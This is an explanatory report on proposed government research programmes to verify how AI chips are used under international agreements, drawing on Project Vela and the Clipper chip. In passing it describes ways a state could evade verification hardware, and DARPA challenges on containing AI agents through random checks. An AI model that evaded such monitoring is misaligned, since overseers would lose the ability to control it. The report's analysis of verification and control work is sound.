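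An AI verification project has no such partner. No office is waiting for the finished device, and no one has specified how accurate it must be or how much it may cost. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, and IFP wants them to use it to prepare verification measures, but neither appears to have proposed a limit precise enough for engineers to work from. Mittelsteadt blames the stalled discussion of AI arms control partly on the lack of verification methods. If he is right, potential funders are waiting for governments to act, even though the missing technology is part of what is holding governments back.

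### Missions and departments

The Commerce Department's CHIPS money was meant to strengthen American industry, so its legal mission explains a lot about why it has not aimed at treaty compliance. That explanation is much weaker for DARPA, whose remit has always been broad. In 1960 the agency took on energy conversion, toxicology and arms-control research. Its director that year, Austin Betts, later said he could not remember treating the agency's famous task of preventing "technological surprise" as a serious mission. DARPA could probably take up chip verification without a new law, and ARIA has even more freedom to choose its subjects.

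Other agencies are also responsible for arms-control technology. In the United States these are mainly the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the State Department, which negotiates agreements. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) reports that in fiscal year 1995 an Air Force laboratory received $11.3 million from seven government bodies to study how to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Department of Energy contributed $3.67 million, ARPA $2.37 million and the State Department $600,000. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which existed to work on agreements of this kind, contributed $150,000, or just over 1% of the total.

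The diplomats who would use AI verification equipment are unlikely to have the budget to develop it. The Energy Department's laboratories have money and decades of experience with instruments that rival states must share, but their arms-control work has been about nuclear weapons. This division of labour is probably one reason none of the programmes is aimed at treaty compliance. But there is no public evidence that DARPA or NIST considered a chip-verification programme and turned it down because it was another agency's responsibility.

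### Secrecy and the Clipper chip

Secrecy makes it harder to use the results of defence research in a treaty. A sensor that detects tampering with an AI accelerator might also protect the electronics in an American missile, and the Pentagon would not want to show China how the sensor works. But an inspection system requires both sides to understand the equipment. Mittelsteadt adds that competition gives states and companies a reason to hide even which of their systems contain AI. It is only conjecture that secrecy influenced the programmes' aims.

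The same is true of a common explanation from the chip industry, that companies and their customers fear government-imposed functions. The standard example is the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and NIST and the Treasury would each hold half, so that investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

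Phone makers did not have to use Clipper, but the government hoped to make it common by buying phones that contained it and making them easier to export. Civil-liberties groups objected to the stored keys, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. The encryption method was also secret, so outsiders could not check it properly.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the phone's owner could use its strong encryption without letting investigators decrypt the calls. Each call began with a block of data identifying the chip whose key investigators needed. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the block was genuine, but it had only 65,536 possible values, so the owner could try random blocks until one passed. The search took less than an hour on average. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government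 had abandoned the plan by 1996.

NVIDIA cited Clipper in August 2025 when it argued against kill switches and backdoors in its GPUs. The comparison is fair for a secret function that one government controls, but weaker for a chip that signs a report about itself and has an open design that two governments have checked. Blaze's attack is a more useful warning for treaty verifiers, because he attacked equipment in his own possession, as a cheating state would. Clipper helps explain why companies would resist installing verification features, but it does much less to explain why research agencies did not try to develop them.

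### Project Vela

The American government has run a large research programme on treaty verification before. ARPA's Project Vela developed ways to detect nuclear explosions and began almost four years before the treaty it is best known for.

The project grew out of a negotiation that had run into technical trouble. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a test ban. They recommended 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships. The network was supposed to identify 90% of underground events as large as a five-kiloton explosion (one kiloton equals 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test.

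Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. Within weeks, data from new tests in Nevada suggested that the number of earthquakes that would look as large as an explosion of a given size was perhaps ten to fifteen times what had been expected. The State Department proposed a study, and the president's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel that December. The panel called for an intensive research programme, as did a second panel, which studied high-altitude tests.

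Killian and senior officials then had to choose who would run the research. The Atomic Energy Commission knew the most about nuclear explosions, but some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing. The officials gave the job to the Pentagon, which assigned it to ARPA on 2 September 1959. According to Sandia Lab News (2023), the commission's weapons laboratories were already studying detection, and Sandia had formed a group called the Buzzer Committee that August.

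The White House therefore set the requirement based on what its negotiators needed. President Eisenhower wanted the researchers to improve detection, not just report its limits. The State Department wanted the work to be open enough for the Soviet Union to see the results.

ARPA divided Vela into three branches:

| Branch | What it tried to detect | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Vela Uniform | Underground explosions | Standard seismographs for about 125 stations in some 40 countries; large groups of linked seismometers; seven experimental nuclear explosions |
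| Vela Sierra | Explosions at high altitude, seen from the ground | Research on optical and radio detectors |
| Vela Hotel | Explosions in space, seen from satellites | Satellites with X-ray, gamma-ray and neutron detectors |

Vela Uniform also studied how a country might hide a nuclear test. In 1964, scientists set off a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion in a bed of salt in Mississippi. Two years later, they set off a much smaller one in the cavity left by the first, to learn how much the cavity would muffle the seismic signal. The equivalent for chip verification would be paying a laboratory to defeat the tamper sensors it had helped develop.

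The National Research Council put spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million (roughly $2 billion at today's prices). If ARPA paid for all of it, seismology took up about 8% of the agency's budget in the 1960s. The same share of DARPA's 2026 budget would be about $330 million. ARPA spent another $262 million on seismic research and equipment from 1970 to 1987, and remained formally involved until 1996. These figures exclude the satellites, for which an early plan called for $100 million over four years.

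Secrecy slowed Vela down as well. The Air Force already had an organisation that detected Soviet tests for intelligence purposes, and it knew far more about the subject than ARPA did. It resented losing control of the research, and Vela's staff had trouble getting its classified data. The White House wanted a system that did not depend on the intelligence agencies, because negotiators would have to discuss it in public.

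### What Vela contributed to the 1963 treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, partly because governments thought seismology was not yet good enough to verify a ban on them.

The first two satellites went up on 17 October, a week after the treaty took effect, though DARPA's *Vela* puts the launch three days after the signing. By then the research had served a political purpose. Sproull told DARPA that his first task as director was to help the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepare testimony to Congress. The senators whose votes the treaty needed wanted to know whether the United States could detect violations, and much of the evidence came from ARPA.

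Sproull acknowledged that Vela Uniform, the branch on underground tests, turned out to be irrelevant to this treaty. The two sides had argued for months over how many on-site inspections to allow each year, with proposals ranging from zero to about ten. Looking back, he believed neither government had really wanted an underground ban.

Later events partly support him. Richards and Zavales report that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. Research had removed one objection to a complete ban, but that was not enough to make governments want one. A ban did not open for signature until 1996, and governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the meantime.

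Vela is therefore a good precedent for starting research before a treaty exists, but a weaker one for starting before negotiations begin, because formal talks had been under way for ten months when ARPA received the assignment. IFP and others who cite Vela as a model sometimes describe it as a project to verify the 1963 treaty, but it began before that treaty existed.

### Seismographs can stay outside

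Most of what Vela built worked at a distance. A seismograph in Norway can record the waves from an underground explosion without permission from Moscow, and a satellite can watch for flashes and radiation from orbit. Checking what an AI chip has computed, however, generally requires equipment inside the other side's data centre.

The Geneva scientists had already discussed how a suspect country might tamper with instruments it controlled. An explosion pushes the ground outwards, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first. Western experts pointed out that someone could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires to reverse the record, and they refused to rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion. A chip's signed report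 raises the same worry, because the country being checked could tamper with the chip.

The three governments banned the tests they thought they could detect from outside and postponed a ban on the rest. An AI agreement that followed this pattern might limit the number or size of large data centres, which satellites can often find. It could not easily distinguish training a new model from running an old one.

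The United States also placed seismographs in friendly countries by presenting them as a contribution to basic science, without disclosing their full surveillance purpose. Chip verification would require more openness to win hosts' trust, since they would inspect every part of the equipment before letting it near a valuable model.

Another difference is that chip companies bring out new designs every year or two, while the physics of nuclear explosions stays the same. The first Vela satellites were designed to last six months and worked for five years. A network tap built for today's accelerators might not fit the next generation's connections. Vela Uniform took most of a decade to reach the accuracy that American negotiators had wanted, and chip companies could release five or more generations in that time. An AI verification programme would do better to concentrate on parts that change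 slowly, such as power meters and seals, or to persuade chip designers to keep a standard connection for monitoring equipment.

On the other hand, AI researchers can experiment much more cheaply. IFP puts the price of a rack of advanced AI hardware at over $3 million. A team could use one rack to try a new way of cheating every week, while Vela Uniform carried out seven nuclear explosions in eight years.

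Even with better instruments, people would still argue about ambiguous evidence. In September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. A double flash is typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but a government panel concluded that this one was probably something else. Sproull thought it was a South African test and suspected that officials had picked the panel to get that answer. A treaty on AI chips would need to settle in advance who judges ambiguous evidence.

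### Would ordinary chip security be enough?

Governments might not need a new Vela if companies will build most of the technology anyway. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of the on-chip features a verifier would use are already common because they help with cybersecurity. AI companies have valuable models to protect from theft, and they can spend more on this than a government research programme is likely to. Makers of game consoles and payment terminals also design their products to resist customers who may open them and try to extract secrets.

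The Soviet delegation made a similar argument in Geneva in 1958, saying that existing earthquake stations would be enough to monitor underground tests. Western scientists estimated that those stations could identify only 5% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion or larger. The figure rose to 50% at five kilotons and 90% at 20. General seismology was a useful starting point, but reaching the accuracy the negotiators wanted took years of dedicated research. This is only one case, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons for preferring a less intrusive system.

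Companies stop improving a product's security when further protection would cost more than it saves, which is a problem for AI chips. If someone hacks a game console, its maker loses some sales and fixes the next model, but a state that defeats a verification chip might gain a secret military advantage. Buyers of accelerators also have no reason to pay for protection against themselves, which is what a treaty verifier needs. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

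They list eleven technical and practical problems for the three layers that depend on hardware. By a rough sorting, about half overlap with things companies already want, such as better secure boot, more accurate power meters and ways to compare a finished chip with its design. The others have no obvious commercial buyer. They include checking whether traffic between chips matches the job the owner declared, detecting data designed to fool a partial rerun, and building small computer clusters that two rival states can guard together.

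Better commercial security could make a verifier's work harder. Confidential computing, for example, would hide a customer's model and data from an inspector. Designers would have to add a limited way for the inspector to check the computation without seeing either, and customers who bought the feature for privacy would probably object.

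## What government research programmes for AI chip verification have been proposed?

Companies are unlikely to build the parts of a verification system that have no commercial buyer, so several researchers and think tanks have asked governments to pay for them. Some proposals would add verification to existing chip programmes, and others would set up a new organisation. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted any of the proposals, although other funders have begun to support some of the work.

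### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, CNAS proposed dividing the work among existing bodies. DARPA would take on the riskiest early research, the Microelectronics Commons would build prototypes, and Natcast would issue a call for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms. The packaging programme could develop tamper-proof casings, and the government's cybersecurity agency could pay people to find flaws. CNAS also suggested working with ARIA, but gave no budget or duration.

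This approach avoided the delay of setting up a new organisation, but it depended on institutions with other priorities. Commerce closed Natcast about nine months later and has since cancelled one of the three packaging awards. DARPA and the Commons are still operating, but neither appears to have announced a programme of this kind.

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who have each directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, proposed a dedicated effort instead. Their essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (IFP, 2025) describes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a FlexHEG prototype and bring it to TRL 5 or 6. Chip companies would then turn the prototype into a product.

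One proposal suggests two possible hosts for a research programme. A DARPA-style programme could pay several teams to try competing designs. A focused research organisation, usually a non-profit set up to reach one technical goal by a deadline, would put everyone in a single team and might work faster. In either case, the proposal recommends developing the design openly so that outsiders can test it and come to trust it. It advises against a collection of separate academic grants because these would probably be slow and have little relevance to the newest hardware.

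In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a scenario in which the American government takes over the development of the most advanced AI, and proposes a verification project at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories to give the government the option of negotiating a slowdown. The paper suggests Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification, and proposes a defence contract with NVIDIA. The project's staff would need less strict security clearances than the people building the AI, which would make it easier to work with other countries. This proposal has no budget or duration either.

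Sandia is probably the best qualified of the suggested hosts, since it has worked on tamper sensors, X-ray imaging of chips and nuclear test detection. But it is a nuclear weapons laboratory, so Chinese engineers are unlikely to be allowed to visit freely.

### A consortium led by CAISI and industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. IFP responded in August with 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. The main one is an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by CAISI and the AI industry, which charities would partly fund.

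AIVEC would first decide which claims about AI computing it wants to verify and when the technology must be ready. It would then fund technical teams, arrange access to hardware and advise diplomats on what could realistically be checked under an agreement. This would give engineers a specification to work from, addressing the lack of a customer that has held back earlier programmes.

IFP considers a version of the programme funded entirely by charities, but thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. The government may be the only body able to persuade rival AI companies to work together, and it knows more about what a treaty would need.

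CAISI's existing work is mostly on AI models. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has previously recommended a staff of 184. CAISI could borrow hardware expertise from NIST's laboratories and the office that runs the CHIPS programmes, since all are part of the Commerce Department.

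IFP also wants CAISI to advise the government on export controls. That could make CAISI an awkward choice to lead a verification project, because Chinese officials would be dealing with an organisation that also helps decide which chips China may buy.

### Testbeds, prizes and a data centre

Verification researchers have trouble getting hardware that they are allowed to open and break. IFP estimates that one leading AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and that an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. AIVEC would ask AI and cloud companies to donate machines, then share them among government, industry and non-profit teams.

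Large donations have a recent precedent. In October 2026, companies including NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to a $2.4 billion package for the consortium behind the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). But the package consists of AI tools and credits for computing time, which let researchers run programs on someone else's accelerator but not cut into it to test a tamper sensor.

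IFP recommends small prizes for problems with a clear goal. One would reward teams that can tell whether a data centre is training a model or running one, using power use, temperature and similar readings. Early evidence suggests this may be easy when the operator isn't hiding anything, so the prize should go to methods that still work when the operator disguises the job.

Another prize would reward faster zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove the result of a computation without revealing the data behind it. An earlier industry competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, with 150 times in one category. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verification, reports that proofs for AI have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, but that researchers have made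 rapid progress in the past two years. An 11-fold speed-up would close only a small part of the historical gap.

Once the parts worked separately, AIVEC would coordinate the building of a data centre that combined them. It would aim for a complete design that could run leading AI models at an acceptable cost, and American intelligence agencies would try to defeat that design.

IFP gives no cost estimate for this data centre. It cites estimates by the research organisation RAND for a different kind, built to protect models from theft, of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full commercial version. IFP would keep the two kinds of data centre separate because verification equipment can create new ways to steal models.

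DARPA would run its own programme to build complete prototypes, following the example of Project Vela, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would run another to fund the underlying science. NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for its X-Labs scheme, so its programme would not require new money from Congress.

### A contest in which the teams try to cheat

IFP's most unusual idea is a competition in which the teams sign mock agreements and then try to break them:

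1. AIVEC asks AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might want.
2. National AI institutes, companies and other teams submit verification systems. Judges look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best entries.
3. Each chosen team receives a research budget and a small cluster, using perhaps less than one megawatt, on which it runs real AI work.
4. The teams agree on rules, such as a ban on training new models.
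5. Teams win prizes for breaking the rules without being caught, or for proving that another team has broken them.

The judges' review on paper would matter because a state might use attacks that no team in the contest is likely to try, such as blackmailing a rival's employee or putting a backdoor in a chip at the factory.

The contest would give verification researchers an opponent with a reason to win, which they rarely have. It would also show how often honest teams attract suspicion, provided that the organisers penalise false accusations. But a few small clusters would produce limited data. If the teams broke the rules 60 times and got caught every time, the true chance of escaping could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to the kinds of cheating the teams had tried. IFP acknowledges that the contest could not match an attack by a leading intelligence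 service.

The hardware might also be expensive. One megawatt can power roughly 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $30 million. A single cluster at the upper limit would use up Ammann and Dalrymple's whole budget, so the contest would need donated machines or much smaller clusters.

| Proposal | Host | Budget | Duration | Deliverable | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | DARPA, NIST, Natcast and other existing bodies | None given | None given | Secure hardware-enabled mechanisms and standards | Not specified |
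| Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025 | DARPA-style programme or focused research organisation | About $30 million | Three years | FlexHEG prototype at TRL 5–6 | Open development |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Energy Department laboratory, perhaps Sandia | None given | None given | Methods for checking compliance with a treaty | Lower clearances; possible foreign partners |
| IFP, 2026 | CAISI and industry, with separate DARPA and NSF programmes | No total given | None given | Testbeds, prizes, prototypes and a verifiable data centre | Shared testbeds; foreign involvement desirable but not required |

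### What governments have actually started

The closest new American programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched on 1 June 2026 in collaboration with CAISI. IFP later named the same three agencies in its plan. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a forum of universities, AI companies and government agencies that will fund university-led research. According to DARPA's request for information, projects last up to a year and receive from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The request drew nearly 130 responses, but DARPA's programme page still describes the forum as planned.

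DARPA's guide for applicants sets out 15 research challenges. Five are about understanding why AI models behave as they do, five about keeping them under control and five about resisting attacks on them. None is about checking how an owner uses AI chips.

The challenge closest to chip verification concerns "AI provenance". It calls for signed records of the models, data and code that make up an AI system, so that an operator can check what is running. A treaty verifier could use similar records to identify an approved model. But DARPA wants them to help the operator catch errors and unexpected changes, and an operator who wanted to deceive an inspector could leave a model out of the records.

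Another challenge, on containing AI agents, mentions random checks on what an agent does. These checks guard against the agent itself, whereas checks under a treaty would guard against the government or company running it.

DARPA plans to update the list every six months, so the first revision is due around December 2026 and could add a challenge on chips. A one-year project would be too short to design, manufacture and attack a new chip, but long enough to test whether an operator can disguise a computing job's power use.

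No government appears to have set up a dedicated chip-verification programme between September and early December 2026. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton urged the British government to move early on verification, as it did in creating the AI Security Institute, but ministers do not appear to have taken up the idea.

Smaller organisations have started work without a government programme. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, which uses network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s and reruns some of the work to check it. The start-up Lucid Computing is operating a testbed on H100 servers inside a government-funded European research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that the institute plans the attacks on the equipment and that Lucid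 does not see the plan in advance. Before testing began, the two sides also agreed on rules for publishing the results, which Amodo reports will include negative findings.

Lucid's testbed comes closest to being a publicly backed programme. It already has an independent attacker, as DARPA's TRUST programme did but most later chip programmes did not. Both projects are still much smaller than anything in IFP's plan.

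### Is $30 million enough?

Ammann and Dalrymple's budget is modest by the standards of earlier chip programmes:

| Programme | Budget | Length | Average per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD | $50 million | Four years | $12.5 million | A tag at TRL 6, but no known product |
| AISS | About $75 million | Four years | $19 million | No published design times |
| Idaho Scientific's processor | $7.8 million | Three years | $2.6 million | In development |
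| Proposed verification programme | About $30 million | Three years | $10 million | Aims for TRL 5–6 |

Compared with SHIELD, $30 million seems low but not absurd. SHIELD's researchers had to invent a new kind of chip, while a FlexHEG prototype could use existing accelerators, network cards and sensors. But FlexHEG has many more parts, and they have to survive attacks by a state.

The figures below show one way to spend the money. They are illustrative, except for the prices of a rack and an accelerator.

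| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 people at $300,000 a year for three years | $18 million |
| AI hardware | One leading rack | $3 million |
| Guarantee processor | Design and two production runs on an old process | $3 million |
| Enclosures, sensors and interlocks | Several versions | $2 million |
| Outside attackers | Ten people at $300,000 for one year | $3 million |
| Accelerators destroyed in tests | 30 at $30,000 | $0.9 million |

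The total is $29.9 million, which leaves nothing for delays or a second team. It therefore suits a focused research organisation better than a DARPA-style competition, in which three teams would have $10 million each. The budget could not pay for a new accelerator with the features built in, because designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process can cost more than $500 million. NVIDIA or one of its competitors would have to develop one.

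A government could easily afford more. Ten million dollars a year is less than a quarter of one percent of DARPA's budget. Granted AI, a website about research funding, reports that NSF's X-Labs can give a single team up to $50 million a year in its main phase.

Finding staff might be harder than finding money. IFP puts the field at barely 50 people, so the 20 engineers in this budget would equal 40% of it. More than 100 people attended the workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026, but many of them came from neighbouring fields such as cryptography. An earlier meeting on treaty verification, which Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, drew about 40. Any new programme would have to recruit experienced chip engineers who are new to the subject, and compete for them with AI companies that pay very well.

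### A prototype in 2029, and then what?

A three-year programme that began in January 2027 would deliver its prototype at the end of 2029, when it might be two or three accelerator generations behind. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more optimistic estimate that good FlexHEG prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, which would mean mid-2028 from the same start.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the features into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If that work began only when the programme ended, it would finish between late 2033 and late 2037. Ansari's deadline for getting such features adopted falls between about 2032 and 2036.

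The two stages could overlap. If NVIDIA joined at the start and began adapting its next design after 18 months, the earliest date would move to 2032. Ammann and Dalrymple therefore want chip designers involved throughout the research, but expect the closest cooperation after the prototype works.

Retrofitted devices avoid the wait for new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, with retrofitting, a basic tamper-evident enclosure would be in use between 2028 and 2030, and a fuller version of FlexHEG between 2029 and 2031 if integration proved easy. Cankaya's network taps also work with existing chips. At the FAR.AI workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a method that might not need retrofitting. An operator would prove that a computer's memory had been erased or contained only agreed data, which would leave little room for secret work.

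But retrofitting all the world's chips would be a large job. The 20.2 million frontier chips counted by Epoch AI would fill about 2.5 million eight-chip servers. If each server took an hour, 1,000 technicians would need about 15 months. If the equipment cost 1% of the price of an H100 per chip, Cankaya's ideal limit, the total would be about $6 billion, or 200 times the proposed research budget. An early agreement could cover only the largest data centres, which would reduce both the time and the cost.

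Even the retrofit schedule may be too slow. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted fully automated AI research by 2028. If they are right, governments might want an agreement before the first FlexHEG prototype is finished. IFP expects that governments would then have to rely on intelligence agencies, large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It recommends that American agencies start improving their methods for finding hidden computing power now. A research programme would still be useful, because inspectors could replace crude restrictions with more precise ones as the equipment became ready.

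### Would China trust a device from DARPA?

Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust a sealed device funded by the Pentagon. IFP concedes that American government involvement could reduce foreign confidence. It says other governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to observe it, but it puts speed ahead of international support.

That is a reasonable choice for early experiments, which mainly aim to find out what works, but it would be a poor choice for the final design. China could discover a problem in 2029 that its engineers would have pointed out in 2027, and fixing it might require a new chip.

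DARPA would probably be most useful if it published a design and a record of every attack on it. China could then make its own copies and check samples of the American ones. Cankaya's proposal would make this easier because it separates the powerful computers that rerun AI work from the very small devices that handle security. Each side would need complete confidence only in the small devices it uses to protect itself.

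Secrecy could undermine this plan. IFP values DARPA for its national-security expertise and wants intelligence agencies to attack the verifiable data centre. An agency that found a way to defeat the equipment might prefer to keep the method secret for use against China. The designers would then continue improving the device without knowing that their own government could defeat it. Lucid's practice of agreeing on publication rules before testing would help, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to accept such rules without exceptions.

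Joint experiments are another way to build trust. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods for checking compliance with a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear explosions. For AI, each country could send a team to attack the other's network tap on a cluster that contained no valuable models, so neither would have to reveal how its best AI systems work.

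IFP's hopes for verification talks with China are hard to reconcile with the rest of its plan, which calls for tighter chip controls, a longer American lead in AI and more spying on Chinese AI companies. IFP reasons that a larger lead would give the United States more time and bargaining power. But Chinese officials might conclude that verification was another way to hold China back, so they would need to see real limits on American companies as well.

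### What companies would gain

Ammann and Dalrymple compare AI to the market for used cars before odometers, when buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled and sellers could not prove it. An AI developer has a similar problem when it wants to show that its model passed a safety test without giving an outsider the model. Verification hardware could also help protect models from theft and sabotage, and reassure customers that they are getting the model they paid for.

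The last of these seems the most likely to sell. According to the FAR.AI account, proving which model is running is commercially useful and achievable with current methods. Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular version. A verifier could use the signatures to check declared work, but would learn nothing from them about a second model running elsewhere.

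Chip designers would bear much of the cost, while AI developers and their customers would get most of the benefit. CNAS proposed rewarding the designers through export licences. For example, for exports to countries with a high risk of smuggling, the government could presume approval for chips with secure location checks and refusal for chips without them. This would give NVIDIA a reason to pay for some of the research itself. The incentive would disappear if the government allowed the same sales without conditions.

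AI companies might also want to make agreements with one another. IFP's example is a promise not to train models on certain dangerous virology data. A company that was the only one to keep the promise might lose business to a less careful competitor, but it could accept the restriction if everyone else could prove they were following it too.

### Surveillance, misuse and competitiveness

A device that reports on AI chips could also report on the people who use them. Advocates say the checks can run inside the data centre, with only a short result leaving it. IFP describes a trusted AI system that would read sensitive records, report whether the operator had broken the agreement and then erase its memory. The operator might try to trick the system with carefully prepared files, so IFP would combine it with other methods.

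Physical sensors protect privacy more simply. According to the FAR.AI account, a power meter on a building collects too little information for anyone to copy a model or read a customer's messages. But its readings are less precise, and an inspector who cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work may ask for more access.

Keeping the data private does not determine who chooses the rules. Ammann and Dalrymple want hardware that can check many different claims and be updated with new rules after installation, so that it does not become obsolete. A government could use the same flexibility to block models that criticise it, and the device would enforce that rule as reliably as a cap on training.

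CNAS says it does not support a switch for shutting chips down at will, and suggests that licences could require approval from several governments and companies. Shared control would work reasonably well between rivals, because China and the United States would each be unlikely to approve a rule that helped the other. It would protect less well against a rule that both governments liked, such as one against models that help people avoid censorship.

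Research programmes could reduce this danger by building narrower tools. A device that could check only whether a cluster was training a model would be hard to use for censorship. Amodo notes that some verification methods work for several rules and others for only one, and has asked governments and companies which claims matter most. Until they answer, a funder has to choose between a general device that is easier to misuse and a specific one that may not suit the eventual agreement.

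One concern about competitiveness is that American companies would bear costs and restrictions that their Chinese competitors would not. IFP shares this concern about purely domestic limits, and argues that verification would allow both countries to accept the same limits. Research alone would cost the companies very little, since testing a prototype on a few donated racks does not oblige anyone to install it. The cost would become serious if Congress required the equipment before other countries had agreed to use it. CNAS warns that rushing mechanisms into use without testing could also force a choice between security and usability, which is a good reason to start the research early.
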